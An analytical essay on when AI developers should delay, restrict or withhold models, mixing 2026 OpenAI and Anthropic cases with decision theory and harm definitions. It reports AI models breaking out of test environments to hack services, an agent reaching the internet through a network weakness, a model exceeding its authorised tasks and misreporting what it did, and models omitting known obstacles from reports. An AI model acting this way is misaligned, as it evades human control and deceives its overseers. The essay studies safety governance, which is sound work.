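# Decision rules for delaying, restricting or withholding advanced AI

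## Delaying, restricting and withholding an AI system

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems have to decide how fast to train them, whether to release them, and to whom. A decision to delay, restrict or withhold the development or release of an AI system to reduce harm is a safety intervention. A delay postpones a step that the developer still intends to take. A restriction allows the step for some users or some uses. Withholding means not releasing the system at all. Developers have made most of these decisions themselves so far, though a government can also impose one.

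Delaying, restricting or withholding an AI system for safety has immediate drawbacks for the developer, its customers and anyone the system would have helped. The harm it is meant to prevent lies in the future and might never have happened. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several rules for weighing the two, and these rules can lead to different decisions from the same facts. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made all three kinds of decision in the second half of 2026.

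### Three decisions of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Soon afterwards OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both events as grounds for a delay. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer but continued smaller training runs and evaluations. OpenAI used the time to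 cut risky workloads off from the internet, extend its monitoring and gather more evidence that the models behaved as intended. The delay addressed the risk of another break-out, perhaps by a model with greater hacking skill.

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no sum of money, but said that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, an expense that continues after the pause. The pause also put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic, its main rival, had insisted days earlier that its own safeguards made a slowdown unnecessary, and Axios noted in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that the two companies might now release models on different schedules while both prepared to list their shares.

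The restriction followed on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had met the Critical threshold, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test it escaped the sandbox of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI nevertheless judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Two days later, the company began offering the model to a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users within days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Only a small group of testers could use it for the most advanced cybersecurity work, a limit that Axios also reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI planned to widen access later through Daybreak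 Blue, a programme for defenders.

OpenAI was concerned about both malicious users and a model taking unauthorised actions on its own. In tests that tried to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT‑5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, which helps to explain the further layers of protection. OpenAI warned that its safety checks could slow or stop lawful work, sometimes work with no obvious link to security. Such delays can also reduce safety, since a defender who has to wait for the tool may leave a flaw open for longer.

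At the end of September, OpenAI withheld GPT‑6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, dropping its October launch after internal tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model tended to go beyond the tasks it had authority to perform, and in some tests it misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "there's a trade-off". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had become less prone to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised action. OpenAI was therefore trying to avert a fairly ordinary harm, an assistant exceeding its instructions and giving a false account of it, but such behaviour could become serious in a system with Critical hacking skills.

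Customers went without a model that was better at complex tasks, but only briefly and with substitutes available. GPT‑6 Astra remained on sale, and OpenAI released GPT‑6.1 Sol, which it said came close to Astra at about one-fifth of the price (Digital Trends, *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*). On 17 November it released GPT‑6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The company therefore withheld one version permanently but delayed the product line by less than two months. It is less clear whether the delay fixed the fault. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter post by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, according to which the new models did about as well as GPT‑6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

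### The harm that did not happen

Nobody can point to a break-in or botched task that these decisions prevented, because it would have happened only if OpenAI had trained or released the model as originally planned. Nothing happens when a developer holds back a system, whether the system is dangerous or safe. The losses in computing power and weeks are easier to see, but the largest loss may be hidden, because nobody knows what customers would have done with GPT‑6.1 Astra in October.

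Simulations fill part of the gap. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the July incident and added decoy targets to test whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure when it could not solve the task honestly. GPT‑5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public product, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. (OpenAI gave 48% at Astra's launch for what appears to be the same comparison, so the exact rate deserves little weight.) These tests measure how a model tends to behave in simulation, so they cannot show how many real attacks were averted. OpenAI also concluded from retrospective testing that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the July incident, which is another counterfactual claim.

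On 20 September, a month after OpenAI announced stricter controls, an agent in training that was supposed to work offline exploited a weakness in the internet's address system and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Bloomberg reports that it resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access. The incident shows that the August controls left a gap, but not how many other gaps they had closed.

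### Two errors

A developer can err by holding back a safe system or by releasing a dangerous one. People tend to discover the second error through the damage it causes, but the first usually stays hidden because nobody observes that the unreleased system would have been harmless. A manager who fears blame will therefore lean towards holding back. However, the developer also has a financial incentive to release, since it loses revenue during a delay, while much of the damage from a bad release would fall on outsiders.

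A developer can err by releasing a dangerous system or by holding back a safe one. With evidence of a given quality, it can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 new systems are dangerous, and that a safety test flags 90% of the dangerous systems and 10% of the safe ones. A developer that holds back every flagged system will stop 45 dangerous systems and 95 safe ones, and will release 5 dangerous ones. If it makes the test more sensitive, so that the test flags 98% of the dangerous systems but also 20% of the safe ones, it will release only 1 dangerous system but hold back 190 safe ones. Most flagged systems are safe at either setting, but that alone does not make it a mistake to hold them back. The choice between the settings depends on how bad each error is, which this example does not specify.

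### Expected value, risk and uncertainty

The standard way to account for the size of the errors is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a bet that pays 10 with probability 0.3 and loses 2 with probability 0.7 has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6. The usual defence of this rule is that someone who follows it through many independent choices will probably do best in total. The defence is weaker when one bad outcome is large enough to end the series, because there are no later choices to make up the loss.

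The calculation needs probabilities. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, as with dice or an insurer's long records of fires, from what people now call Knightian uncertainty, where the possible outcomes can be listed but their probabilities cannot be given. New AI models fall between the two. There are test results, but few earlier releases to draw on, and each model differs from the last in the abilities that matter. When OpenAI first warned about Astra in August, it wrote only that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". OpenAI tightened its monitoring of Astra, even though that statement is consistent with a probability of either 1% or 90%.

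Many decision theorists argue that anyone who acts has implicitly put bounds on the probabilities involved. For example, someone who refuses a bet at ten to one acts as if the chance of winning is too low for those odds. Critics reply that a probability inferred from a choice describes the choice but gives no reason for making it. Those who accept this reply look for rules that work without probabilities, such as maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

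### The release table

The numbers in the following table are invented to try out the rules on one common case. A developer has three options and does not know whether its system is safe or dangerous. Each payoff combines all the good and bad consequences, in arbitrary units, with zero for a world in which the system is never released.

| Option | System is safe | System is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
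| Release | 100 | −1,000 |
| Delay | 80 | −50 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |

A delay causes a loss of 20 if the system is safe, because the benefits arrive late. If the system is dangerous, the delay gives the developer time to find the fault and avoid most of the damage, leaving a loss of 50. Restriction has no row of its own because it combines the other options, as when OpenAI released Astra for general work but withheld its advanced cyber functions from most users.

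Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous. The expected values are then:

- Release: 100(1 − p) − 1,000p = 100 − 1,100p
- Delay: 80(1 − p) − 50p = 80 − 130p
- Withhold: 0

Release and delay have equal expected value when 100 − 1,100p = 80 − 130p, which gives p = 20/970, or about 2.1%. Delay and withholding have equal expected value when 80 − 130p = 0, which gives p = 80/130, or about 61.5%. Release therefore has the highest expected value when p is below about 2.1%, delay when p is between about 2.1% and 61.5%, and withholding when p is above about 61.5%.

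| Probability of danger | Release | Delay | Withhold | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 78.7 | 0 | Release |
| 5% | 45 | 73.5 | 0 | Delay |
| 30% | −230 | 41 | 0 | Delay |
| 70% | −670 | −11 | 0 | Withhold |

Each threshold is C/(C + B), where C is what the more cautious option loses if the system is safe and B is what it saves if the system is dangerous. The more cautious option is better when p exceeds this threshold. Between release and delay, C is 20 and B is 950, so delay is better once the chance of danger exceeds about 2%. The same figures show which of the two alarm settings above is better, if an alarm leads to a delay and no alarm leads to a release. The more sensitive setting avoids 4 dangerous releases, which saves 4 × 950 = 3,800, and adds 95 needless delays, which lose 95 × 20 = 1,900. It is therefore the better setting, even though about four in five of its alarms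 are false.

Delay does well here because the table assumes that it loses little value and is effective, and an advocate of speed would dispute both assumptions. Suppose that the wait is long and the tests are poor, so that delay yields 40 if the system is safe and −600 if it is dangerous. Delay is then never the best option. Releasing the system is best if the probability that it is dangerous is below about 9.1%, and withholding it is best above that. Much of the disagreement over pauses concerns these two payoffs, which depend on how much is lost by waiting and how much anyone learns or repairs in the meantime.

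The table rests on three assumptions. One is the baseline, the course of events with which the payoffs are compared. Withholding yields zero in both columns, as if nothing else could cause the same danger, but a competitor's system might. The zero is harmless in itself, because adding the same amount to every cell of a column does not change the ranking by expected value.

The second is the probability p. A rough range is enough if it lies between the thresholds. For example, anyone who puts p between 5% and 50% should delay, whatever the exact figure. A range from 1% to 5% contains a threshold, so comparing expected values gives no single answer until someone narrows the range.

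The third assumption is that the table's two columns cover every possibility. When the total probability of danger is 13%, the table gives delay an expected value of 63.1. But suppose the 13% consists of a 5% chance of a fault that a delay would expose and an 8% chance of one that every test would miss and that would do its full damage later, so that delay, like release, has a value of −1,000 in the second case. The expected value of delay then drops to 0.87 × 80 − 0.05 × 50 − 0.08 × 1,000 = −12.9. Release stays at −43, so withholding, at zero, is the best of the three.

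## Harm compared with what would otherwise have happened

The choice of baseline can change which options count as harmful, though it does not affect the release table's ranking by expected value. Which options count as harmful matters because many people hold that a developer has a stronger duty to avoid causing harm than to provide benefits, and a developer cannot apply that duty without a definition of harm.

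According to the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. The account compares her condition with what it would have been without the act, not with what it was before, so a drug that slows a patient's decline benefits her even though her health gets worse. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes this as the most widely accepted definition of harm and builds a mathematical measure on it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), which proposes a different account, reports that the philosopher Ben Bradley thinks this one faces seemingly fatal counterexamples. Bradley finds two problems especially serious: harms that a second cause would have produced anyway, and failures to benefit.

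### Harm that would have happened anyway

Bradley imagines that Batman drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if the heart attack hadn't, so the counterfactual comparative account implies that the heart attack did him no harm, which is hard to believe.

The same problem arises when two companies are about to release similar AI systems. Suppose that criminals use one developer's model to shut down a hospital's computers, and that a rival's model, due out the next day, would have let them do the same. On the counterfactual comparative account, the developer's release did not harm the patients. If each company releases because the other will, the account implies that neither harms anyone, although the patients would have been better off if both had held back.

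Beckers and colleagues avoid this result with a causal model, which is a set of variables and equations for how each variable depends on the others. On their definition, an act causes an outcome if changing the act would change the outcome while we hold some other variables at their actual values. The cannonball did not kill Batman. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Similarly, the criminals did not use the rival's model. If we hold that fact fixed and the developer does not release its model, the hospital stays open. Richens and colleagues reach such verdicts by measuring harm along selected causal paths. When Alice robs Bob moments before Eve would have done so, they leave out the path by which Alice's theft prevented Eve's.

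Neither repair implies that holding back would have helped the patients. If the rival's model was coming, a delay would have given them only one more day before the same shutdown. Whether the release caused the harm matters for blame and compensation, but a developer choosing between release and delay needs to know what each option would change. The argument that someone else will release it anyway can therefore be a good reason to think a delay is pointless, even though it is a poor defence against a charge of causing harm.

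A developer may also claim that its release prevented something worse. Beckers and colleagues discuss an automated car that cannot stop in time and steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob, less than a collision would have. On their definition, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because doing nothing would have left him worse off. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and let him steer. If he would have fared better that way and the causal model includes that option, the car did strictly harm him. A company that releases a flawed system to head off a rival's worse one faces the same objection from anyone who thinks a restricted release was possible.

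### Harming and failing to benefit

Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, so the counterfactual comparative account implies that she harmed him. Most people would say that she merely failed to benefit him. Richens and colleagues deal with the case by comparing each act with a default action, which the person applying the definition must choose. If the default is that Alice keeps her clubs, keeping them does no harm. If she is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, and keeping them harms him.

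Suppose a company has a medical AI system that finds tumours doctors miss, and it withholds the system for a year to carry out safety checks. Some patients die whom the system would have saved. Such deaths are among the worst consequences that critics of delay point to. The company harmed those patients if the default for comparison is release, but failed to benefit them if the default is the care they already had.

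Richens and colleagues discuss two cases similar to this one. In the first, a doctor does not give a treatment that guidelines require, and the patient dies. The natural default is the required treatment, so the doctor harmed the patient. In the second, a bystander with no duty of care also does nothing. The default here is no treatment, so the bystander did no harm, though the failure to help may still be morally reprehensible. A developer that has never sold or promised its system resembles the bystander. It is more like the doctor if hospitals have paid for the system or have stopped employing the people who used to read the scans. Withdrawing a medical system already in use is therefore easier to describe as harm than refusing to release a new one, even if the same number of patients die.

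People can also disagree about the default once a system is in use. Beckers and colleagues imagine a hospital whose scan-reading system is more accurate overall than doctors but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what would have happened if a doctor had read the scan, since a doctor would probably have found the tumour. The hospital argues that using the system was the best available policy, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy.

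In each of these cases, the choice of default depends on what the agent already owed the person affected. Someone who argues that a developer must release a medical system because withholding it harms patients has therefore assumed much of the conclusion. Patients' deaths during a delay count against it, but calling them harms adds nothing to the argument unless there is a separate reason to think the patients were entitled to the system.

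### Measuring counterfactual harm

Richens and colleagues turn the comparison into a quantity. Let a be the act, y the outcome that followed, and y* an outcome that might have followed from the default action. U is the utility of an outcome, a number for how well off the person is. In the simplest case, where utility depends only on the outcome, the harm is

h(a, y) = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max{0, U(y*) − U(y)},

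where the sum runs over all outcomes y* and P(y* | a, y) is the probability that the default would have led to y*, given what actually happened. The "max" ensures that only shortfalls count. The benefit has the same formula with the two utilities exchanged. Averaging over the outcomes that an act might have gives its expected harm and expected benefit before anyone performs it. Richens and colleagues prove that the expected benefit minus the expected harm equals the expected utility of the act minus that of the default.

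Their main example is a disease that kills half of the patients who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. For 1,000 patients the results are:

| | Recover | Die | Saved by treatment | Die but would have recovered untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 500 | 500 | – | – |
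| Treatment 1 | 800 | 200 | 300 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 800 | 200 | 400 | 100 |

Of 1,000 patients given treatment 1, 400 are unaffected by it. Half of these recover unaided, and the other 200 die, as they would have without treatment. Treatment 2 kills 200 of 1,000 patients through an allergic reaction. Half of them would have recovered without it, assuming that the allergy is unrelated to a patient's ability to survive the disease. If recovery has a utility of 1 and death 0, both treatments have an expected utility of 0.8, but the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, and a rule based only on expected utility cannot explain that preference.

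To express it, they subtract a penalty for harm from the utility, V = U − λh, where λ is the degree of harm aversion. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. A simpler method, counting a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1, gives the same result for the disease as described but can fail if conditions change. Suppose treatment 1 now kills 100 people who would have recovered and treatment 2 kills no such people, while both recovery rates stay at 80%. The adjusted score depends only on treatments and outcomes, whose frequencies haven't changed, so treatment 1 still scores higher. No fixed scoring of treatments and outcomes can pick the less harmful treatment in both situations.

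Richens and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a person's utility depends to some degree on outcomes, and there are at least two alternatives to the default, then for any objective defined only on circumstances, acts and outcomes, some change in the environment will make it favour a needlessly harmful act. An act is needlessly harmful if it has more expected harm than an alternative with at least as much expected utility. Retraining the AI system in the new environment does not help. The objective with the harm penalty never favours such an act. The proof shows that a damaging change exists but not how likely it is, and the whole result is relative to the chosen default.

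Harm aversion also differs from risk aversion. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and give her back the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, and cancels the investment if the penalty is strong enough. A sufficiently harm-averse assistant makes the trade, because it measures harm against leaving the investment alone, and cancelling would often leave Alice with less money than she would otherwise have had. Cancelling an AI product to reduce the spread of possible outcomes can likewise harm people who would have gained from it.

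In practice, giving up a little utility may avoid much of the harm. Using a model fitted to trials of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a dose below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%. However, the calculation needs a causal model of what would have happened to the same patient on a different dose, which researchers cannot observe in any trial. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an outside observer cannot infer from an AI system's behaviour alone how much harm its decisions cause according to its internal model. An inspector who saw only a medical system's choices therefore could not confirm that it was averse to harm in the intended sense.

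### A default utility

Beckers and colleagues judge harm against a default utility, a level of well-being called d, instead of a default action. An act harms a person if the outcome's utility for them is below d and the act, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. In the United States, where waiters expect tips, d is the utility of receiving a tip, so a diner who leaves none harms the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, d is lower and the same act does no harm.

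A companion paper gives the amount. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, take either the default utility or the utility of the alternative outcome, whichever is lower, and subtract the utility of the actual outcome. (A negative result counts as zero.) They apply the idea to a patient who can take medication, which keeps her stable with a utility of 0.5, or have surgery, which cures her with a utility of 1 but kills her with probability p. Let p be 10%. Surgery then has the higher expected utility, 0.9 against 0.5. If the patient regards anything short of full health as unacceptable, d is 1, and her expected shortfall is 0.5 with medication and 0.1 with surgery, so surgery is less harmful. If she has lived with the medication for years and d is 0.5, medication does no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.05. The choice that minimises harm has switched to medication,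 although no probability or outcome has changed. (Beckers and colleagues measure both shortfalls in the first case from d. Their stricter formula gives 0.45 and 0.05, with the same ranking.)

Beckers and colleagues object to the no-treatment default in the two-treatment example because it implies that a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Anyone who only wanted to minimise harm would then prefer no treatment to treatment 2, and 500 patients in every 1,000 would die instead of 200. Under the penalised objective, no treatment ranks above treatment 2 once λ exceeds 3, because 0.8 − 0.1λ is then less than 0.5. Beckers and colleagues instead set the default at recovery and compare each treatment with every alternative. By their count, treatment 2 harms 20% of patients, and treatment 1 harms the 16% who die on it but would have survived on treatment 2.

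Richens and colleagues reply that medicine normally measures harm against a placebo, and that a treatment that works less well than another is less beneficial, not harmful. They also argue that a default utility blames people for failing to help. Suppose Eve will rob Bob unless he is holding a golf club, and Alice, who does not know this, does not give him one of hers. The robbery counts as a harm only if the default is higher than Bob's utility after it. But then Alice also harmed Bob, because he would not have been robbed if she had given him a club. By the same reasoning, a developer that withheld a defensive security tool would harm everyone hackers robbed in the meantime.

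### Three defaults for one delayed system

The release table gives delay a payoff of 80 if the system is safe and −50 if it is dangerous. With no such system as the default, the comparison is with zero in both cases. With release on schedule as the default, it is with 100 and −1,000. For a third default, suppose that customers would otherwise have had a rival's weaker but well-tested system, worth 60 in both cases, and leave the other payoffs as they are. The effects of the delay, on Richens and colleagues' definition, are then:

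| Default | If the system is safe | If the system is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| No such system | Benefit of 80 | Harm of 50 |
| Released on schedule | Harm of 20 | Benefit of 950 |
| Rival's system in its place | Benefit of 20 | Harm of 110 |

If the default utility takes the same values, Beckers and colleagues' formula gives the same harms except in the last cell. The harm there is 50, because the developer could not have given its customers the 60 and its best alternative was to withhold the system, which has a utility of zero. Both calculations treat everyone affected as one person, but a delay may harm a patient while benefiting a potential victim of hacking.

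The default matters only to a developer that weighs harms and benefits differently. At a 5% probability of danger, delay has an expected value of 73.5 and release has one of 45. A harm-averse developer subtracts a penalty of λ times the expected harm from each. If the default is that no such system exists, the expected harm is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 for release and 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 for delay, so any penalty strengthens the case for delay. If the default is release on schedule, the expected harm is zero for release and 0.95 × 20 = 19 for delay. Delay then scores 73.5 − 19λ, which is below 45 when λ exceeds 1.5. A developer with a penalty that high would release the system at once, even though delay has the higher expected value.

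This result is a reason for caution about using the announced schedule as the default. A company could make a delay count as harm by announcing its launch date early, or ensure that no delay counted as harm by announcing no date. Using the rival's system as the default is open to a different abuse, because almost any release looks harmless compared with that of a careless enough rival. Some developers' safety policies nevertheless use competitors' systems as a baseline. Beckers and colleagues suggest replacing the single default with an interval, so that small departures count as neither harm nor benefit. A delay of a few weeks to a product whose predecessor stays on sale, as with GPT‑6.1 Astra, might well fall within that interval.

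### Whether harms should count for more

Common moral judgements support giving harms extra weight. Most people would think it wrong for a hospital to kill a healthy visitor and use his organs to save five patients, even though a simple count of lives would favour it. Beckers and colleagues point out that if the default is everyone's current state of health, taking the organs harms the visitor, while leaving him alone harms nobody. The medical principle "first, do no harm" seems to express the same asymmetry. It also fits an AI release that exposes outsiders to a danger they never accepted, since a delay would leave most people as they were.

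In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) reject the asymmetry for medical treatment. In their example, 49% of patients recover with a treatment and 21% without it, so treating everyone produces the most recoveries. These trial results don't show how many patients the treatment harms. It could save 28% and harm none, save 49% and harm 21%, or fall somewhere in between. A doctor who gave each harm three times the weight of a benefit would treat in the first case but refuse in the second, since 3 × 21 is more than 49. Refusing would reduce recoveries from 49 to 21 in every 100 patients, and Dawid and Senn "find it hard to construe this as ethical".

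Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, trace the asymmetry to the idea that treating a patient counts as doing something and withholding treatment does not. Withholding a drug from a patient whom it would kill saves one life, and so does giving it to a patient who would die without it. If the two count equally, ordinary trial results are enough to make the decision, and the unknown share of harmed patients is not needed. In a reply to critics, *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) argue that people who reason with counterfactuals and people who avoid them will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings, though this does not cover the case of the doctor who triples the harms.

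The argument for equal weights is strong when a planner decides for a large population, because the treatment might harm or save anyone, and equal weights give everyone the best chance of recovery. The argument applies only partly to AI. Dawid and Senn assume that good data have established both recovery rates, and nobody has comparable data on a new model. The missing data are a bigger problem for the harm-averse planner, who must also know how many people would have fared better under the default.

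The planner's argument is weaker when the same people always lose. Beckers and colleagues note that the medical debate has been about harm to individuals, and propose a separate penalty for policies whose average harm to an identifiable group is well above the average for everyone. The losses from a long delay to a cancer-detecting system would fall mainly on people with cancer, and those from a faulty release might fall mainly on patients at a few badly defended hospitals. A planner could take these concentrated losses into account while still weighting harms and forgone benefits equally for each person.

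## Risk measured against competitors' systems

Under their safety policies, several AI companies judge a new model at least partly by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to that already present in a stated baseline. Engineers who follow established safety standards estimate absolute risk, the total danger, by assessing how likely and how severe a harm is before and after protective measures, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). AI developers often find a comparison easier. Catastrophes are rare and leave little evidence for an absolute estimate, but an evaluator can still compare two models, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London.

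How much risk a new model adds depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) separates a pre-AI baseline, the world without modern AI systems (for example, with only the technology of 2023), from a post-AI baseline, which includes the riskiest models already available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 1% chance of success with textbooks and a search engine, 4% with the most dangerous model on the market and 4.4% with a new one. The new model raises the chance of success by 3.4 percentage points over the pre-AI baseline but only 0.4 over the post-AI baseline. Both figures are correct, but Alaga and Chen found that developers' policies were inconsistent in specifying which baseline they used.

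*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates risks such as cyberattacks first without language models, from historical frequencies and past cases, and then with them. It notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no such pre-AI baseline. All of the risk of losing control therefore counts as marginal if the baseline is the world before AI, but the marginal risk can look small if the baseline includes existing AI and one company has already built a system that might escape.

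### What the company policies allow

Williams and colleagues found that thirteen organisations had published a safety framework by October 2025, and that at least six of these referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors.

| Company | Role of competitors' models | Conditions or reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may reduce safeguards if another developer has a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones | It must confirm the facts, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer |
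| Anthropic (May 2025) | It may lower safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones | Its own added risk would be small; it must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| Google DeepMind | It may lower security for a model that is not meaningfully different from public models with weaker security | Extra security does little good unless the whole industry adopts it |
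| Meta | A model counts as critical only if a catastrophe scenario would not occur without it | No detailed justification |
| Microsoft | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including models that anyone can download | No detailed justification |
| Amazon | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which may include other models | No detailed justification |

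Suppose two companies' models would each enable the same attack. Read literally, Meta's test would classify neither as critical, because the attack would still occur if only one were withheld. The example of Batman's heart attack raises the same problem. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework made adoption of its safety measures partly dependent on whether other companies adopted similar ones. The company dropped that line in September, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises the September version for allowing marginal risk relative to competitors' systems to justify a deployment.

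### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. It applies if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability, the levels at which OpenAI requires special safeguards, and does so without comparable protections. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its own safeguards for that type of danger, on four conditions:

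- OpenAI assesses that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than those of the other developer.
- It shares information to support that claim.

The reason OpenAI gives is that the other system would raise the baseline risk and limit how far OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it.

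These conditions require much more than a rival having released something dangerous. However, OpenAI does not quantify a "meaningful" increase, and it makes the assessment itself. It must stay more protective than a careless rival, but the difference can be small. If every company adopted the same clause, one careless developer could lead all the others to lower their protections to just above its own level.

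The clause may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the whole Preparedness Framework in August 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI still used the framework's existing threshold to classify Astra as Critical.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The first version, in 2023, allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to the one in the table. The promise to pause was therefore already conditional when Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

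Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It will not commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally. Its reason is that if one developer paused while others moved ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful would lose their ability to do safety research. An appendix contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

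- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument for their own, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay until it can.
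- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these commits Anthropic to a delay when several companies are about equally advanced and one of them is careless, which is when the pressure to release is greatest. In that case Anthropic must instead meet procedural requirements. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on a marginal argument, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from going ahead, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the risk report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, rather than by the chief executive and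 one other officer as usual.

Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from 8 July, leaves the three commitments unchanged and adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. It also changes when the first two commitments apply by redefining "highly capable". In February the term meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The July definition requires either a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research.

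People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. The person who led the rewrite defends it in *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, but concedes that readers could easily have thought the company had promised to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy quotes an earlier description of such commitments, in which developers would delay if their safeguards were not ready. The commenter finds it strange to read into this an unstated exception for cases where rivals do not delay.

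In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called the postponement proactive and said no safety incident had prompted it. A developer can evidently pause without a binding rule, but competitors and governments cannot rely on such a pause as they could on a commitment, because the company is free to end it.

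### Whether the danger already exists

All these clauses rest on the argument that when a competitor's system already creates a danger, one company's restraint would burden that company without removing the danger or preventing any harm. Williams and colleagues grant that this is intuitively reasonable, since a company may well ask why it should spend time and money on safeguards that do not make the world appreciably safer.

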